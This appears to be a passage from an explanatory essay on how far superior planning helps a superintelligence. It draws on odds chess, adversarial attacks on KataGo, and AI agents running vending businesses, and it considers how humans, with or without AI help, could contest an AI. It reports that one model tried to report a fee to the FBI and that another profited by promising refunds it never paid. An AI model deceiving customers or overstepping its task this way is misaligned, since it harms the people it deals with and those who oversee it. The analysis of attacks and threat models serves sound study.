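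The humans did much better with more time. Leela's results at rook odds correspond to a rating of 2909 in blitz and 2321 in slow games. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the odds programs, estimates that a human would need a rating of about 2400 to play Leela evenly in slow chess at rook odds, and about 2600 at knight odds. His estimates are not independent, and he had only two knight-odds games from this event.

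*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost a blitz match to Leela by 9.5 to 4.5, even though Leela played without one of its rooks. Nakamura also had the advantage of the white pieces in eight of the fourteen games.

In a 2026 contest, Leela played with a larger handicap, giving up its queen while the human gave up only a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games against strong masters. Kaufman then allowed three minutes per player plus one second per move, and the American grandmaster Jeffery Xiong eventually won by 20 to 14, though several other grandmasters failed. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so even one extra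 second per move helped considerably.

The engines do this by relying on human mistakes. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a forum discussion, explains that developers generate training games in which one network plays a piece down against another that imitates humans. Sadler, an English grandmaster, writes that playing the best moves at odds matters much less than creating and maintaining tension. Leela often has to make its position even worse, for example by sacrificing more pawns, to create winning chances.

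These plans are bets on the opponent's mistakes. An opponent who never made a mistake would win with an extra rook, and Leela's further sacrifices would only make it lose sooner. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* says the online records may make Leela look stronger than it is, so the Jerusalem games are better evidence.

Chess is also unusually favourable to a planner. Both players can see the whole board, the rules never change, and the engine can test a line of play repeatedly before moving. The human can't leave the table, ask another engine for help or bring in extra pieces. Odds chess shows that superior planning can overcome a large disadvantage in such a setting, but that an opponent with enough extra material and time can still win.

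### Beating superhuman Go programs

A planner can be far better than humans on average and still have a weakness that an opponent can exploit repeatedly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

Researchers trained an attacking program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position to see how it would respond, but it couldn't inspect the network's internal settings. An early version tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked that trick, the attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which KataGo failed to protect, and then to capture the whole ring.

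The ring attack won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level. Training the attacking program took less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. Human experts could learn the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Yet the attacking program was otherwise so weak that it lost to amateurs.

Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 72 percent of games. KataGo lost because it misjudged the ring, and a long search that relies on a faulty judgement can still pick the wrong move.

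Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. They examined versions of KataGo that had trained on examples of the ring attack. They trained another version over nine rounds, in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to resist them. They also built a Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the original type caused the weakness.

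The defences often worked against attacks the programs had already met. The version with special training never lost to the original attacker, but after the researchers retrained that attacker against it, the attacker won 92 percent of games. The table gives results for other new attacks.

| Defence | Positions KataGo examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
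| Training on examples, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The program with a different type of network also lost to ring attacks. The attackers in the second row and the last two rows still used rings, with changes that a human could easily handle. Training the attacker that won 81 percent took less than 5 percent of the computing used for the defended program.

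The defences made some attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues think a robust Go program may be possible with larger changes to its design. But the results suggest that a planner can beat every human without being hard to exploit. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its training gave it little practice against a strange strategy that it would never use.

A superintelligence might be harder to attack this way. KataGo stayed the same while the attackers practised, and they could lose as many games as they liked. People facing a superintelligence might have no copy to practise on and only one chance. The superintelligence might also notice the attack and change its behaviour, which the versions of KataGo in these tests couldn't do during a match.

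### AI agents running a business

Running a small business is closer to Barak and Edelman's question than a board game is. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had language models run a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the takings.

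Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock over five runs. A human who tried the task once finished with about $840. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. In some, the model lost track of orders or acted as if goods had arrived when they hadn't, and few of these runs recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, found that it was still being charged the daily fee, and tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime. The failures didn't clearly coincide with the model's memory filling up.

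In Anthropic's Project Vend (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month and lost money. Staff talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

Later models have done better. Andon Labs made a harder version, Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a year of trading and includes some suppliers who try to overcharge. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, far below the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs had estimated a good strategy could make. Some of the model's profit came from dishonesty, such as promising customers refunds and not paying them. In a real business, that could lead to complaints or lawsuits that a one-year score might leave out.

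These trials show that a model can make each decision competently and still lose track of a business. They provide little evidence about the limits of superintelligence, because forgetting an order is a fault that better systems can fix. They also test only part of Barak and Edelman's claim, because a vending machine's owner gets sales figures every day, while a company that enters a new industry may wait years to learn whether it was right.

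### Unaided humans

How much a planner would gain from greater intelligence depends on its opponent. A superintelligence would have its largest advantages against humans without AI. It could look further ahead, react sooner and find responses nobody had thought of. The number of possible futures would still grow exponentially with the number of steps, so a millionfold advantage in computing might let it look only six steps further. But it would usually win if it could see ten steps ahead and its opponents could see four.

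A human who plays matching pennies by tossing a fair coin can still hold a superintelligence to an average gain of zero, as long as it can't see or predict the toss. A superintelligence also can't deduce a fact that has left no trace in anything it can observe. For example, it may be able to guess or influence where a council will build a ferry terminal, but it can't look up the decision before the council has made it.

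A planner that usually avoids defeat in a single contest can still often fail at a plan that depends on surviving several. In blitz games that it started a rook down, the chess engine Leela avoided defeat against top grandmasters in 50 of 59, or 85 percent. At that rate, a plan that had to survive five independent contests would succeed only about 44 percent of the time. To succeed reliably, a superintelligence would need either a much higher rate or a way to recover from defeats.

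### Humans with capable AI

If humans have good AI assistants, the superintelligence's advantage in foresight shrinks, because the assistants can examine possible futures, search for flaws in its plans and suggest responses. The attacks on KataGo are an encouraging precedent, because a program that lost to amateurs found a way to beat a superhuman player. But that program could practise against KataGo, and humans might not be able to practise against a superintelligence.

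Speed may be a greater difficulty. If the damage from an attack doubles every hour and a committee takes eight hours to approve a response, the damage will be 256 times as large when the response begins. The humans could let their assistants respond without approval, but Barak and Edelman's comparison supposes that the humans make the decisions. They could also agree in advance on a policy for likely attacks and let the assistants carry it out. People would then still control the policy, but it would help only with attacks they had thought of.

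Human oversight may also become a greater disadvantage as AI improves. Barak and Edelman note that teams of humans and chess engines beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared in 2017, and presume that the human partner was no longer needed. In a business or a war, people may still contribute knowledge that the AI lacks, and others may trust them more, but it is uncertain how long that will remain useful.

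### Equal superintelligences

A superintelligence gains no relative advantage from seeing further or reacting faster when its opponent is an equal. The superintelligence must also prepare for more contingencies, because its opponent has more good replies than a human would. In a symmetric, zero-sum contest, neither side can guarantee a positive average gain. If one side starts with fewer resources, it can't expect the other to make the mistakes that Leela relies on when it plays without a rook.

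Two superintelligences might both still do much better than humans at problems that don't set them against each other, such as designing a sea wall or curing a disease. They could also both gain by trading. But each might have secrets that the other couldn't work out, and a third superintelligence could side with either one.
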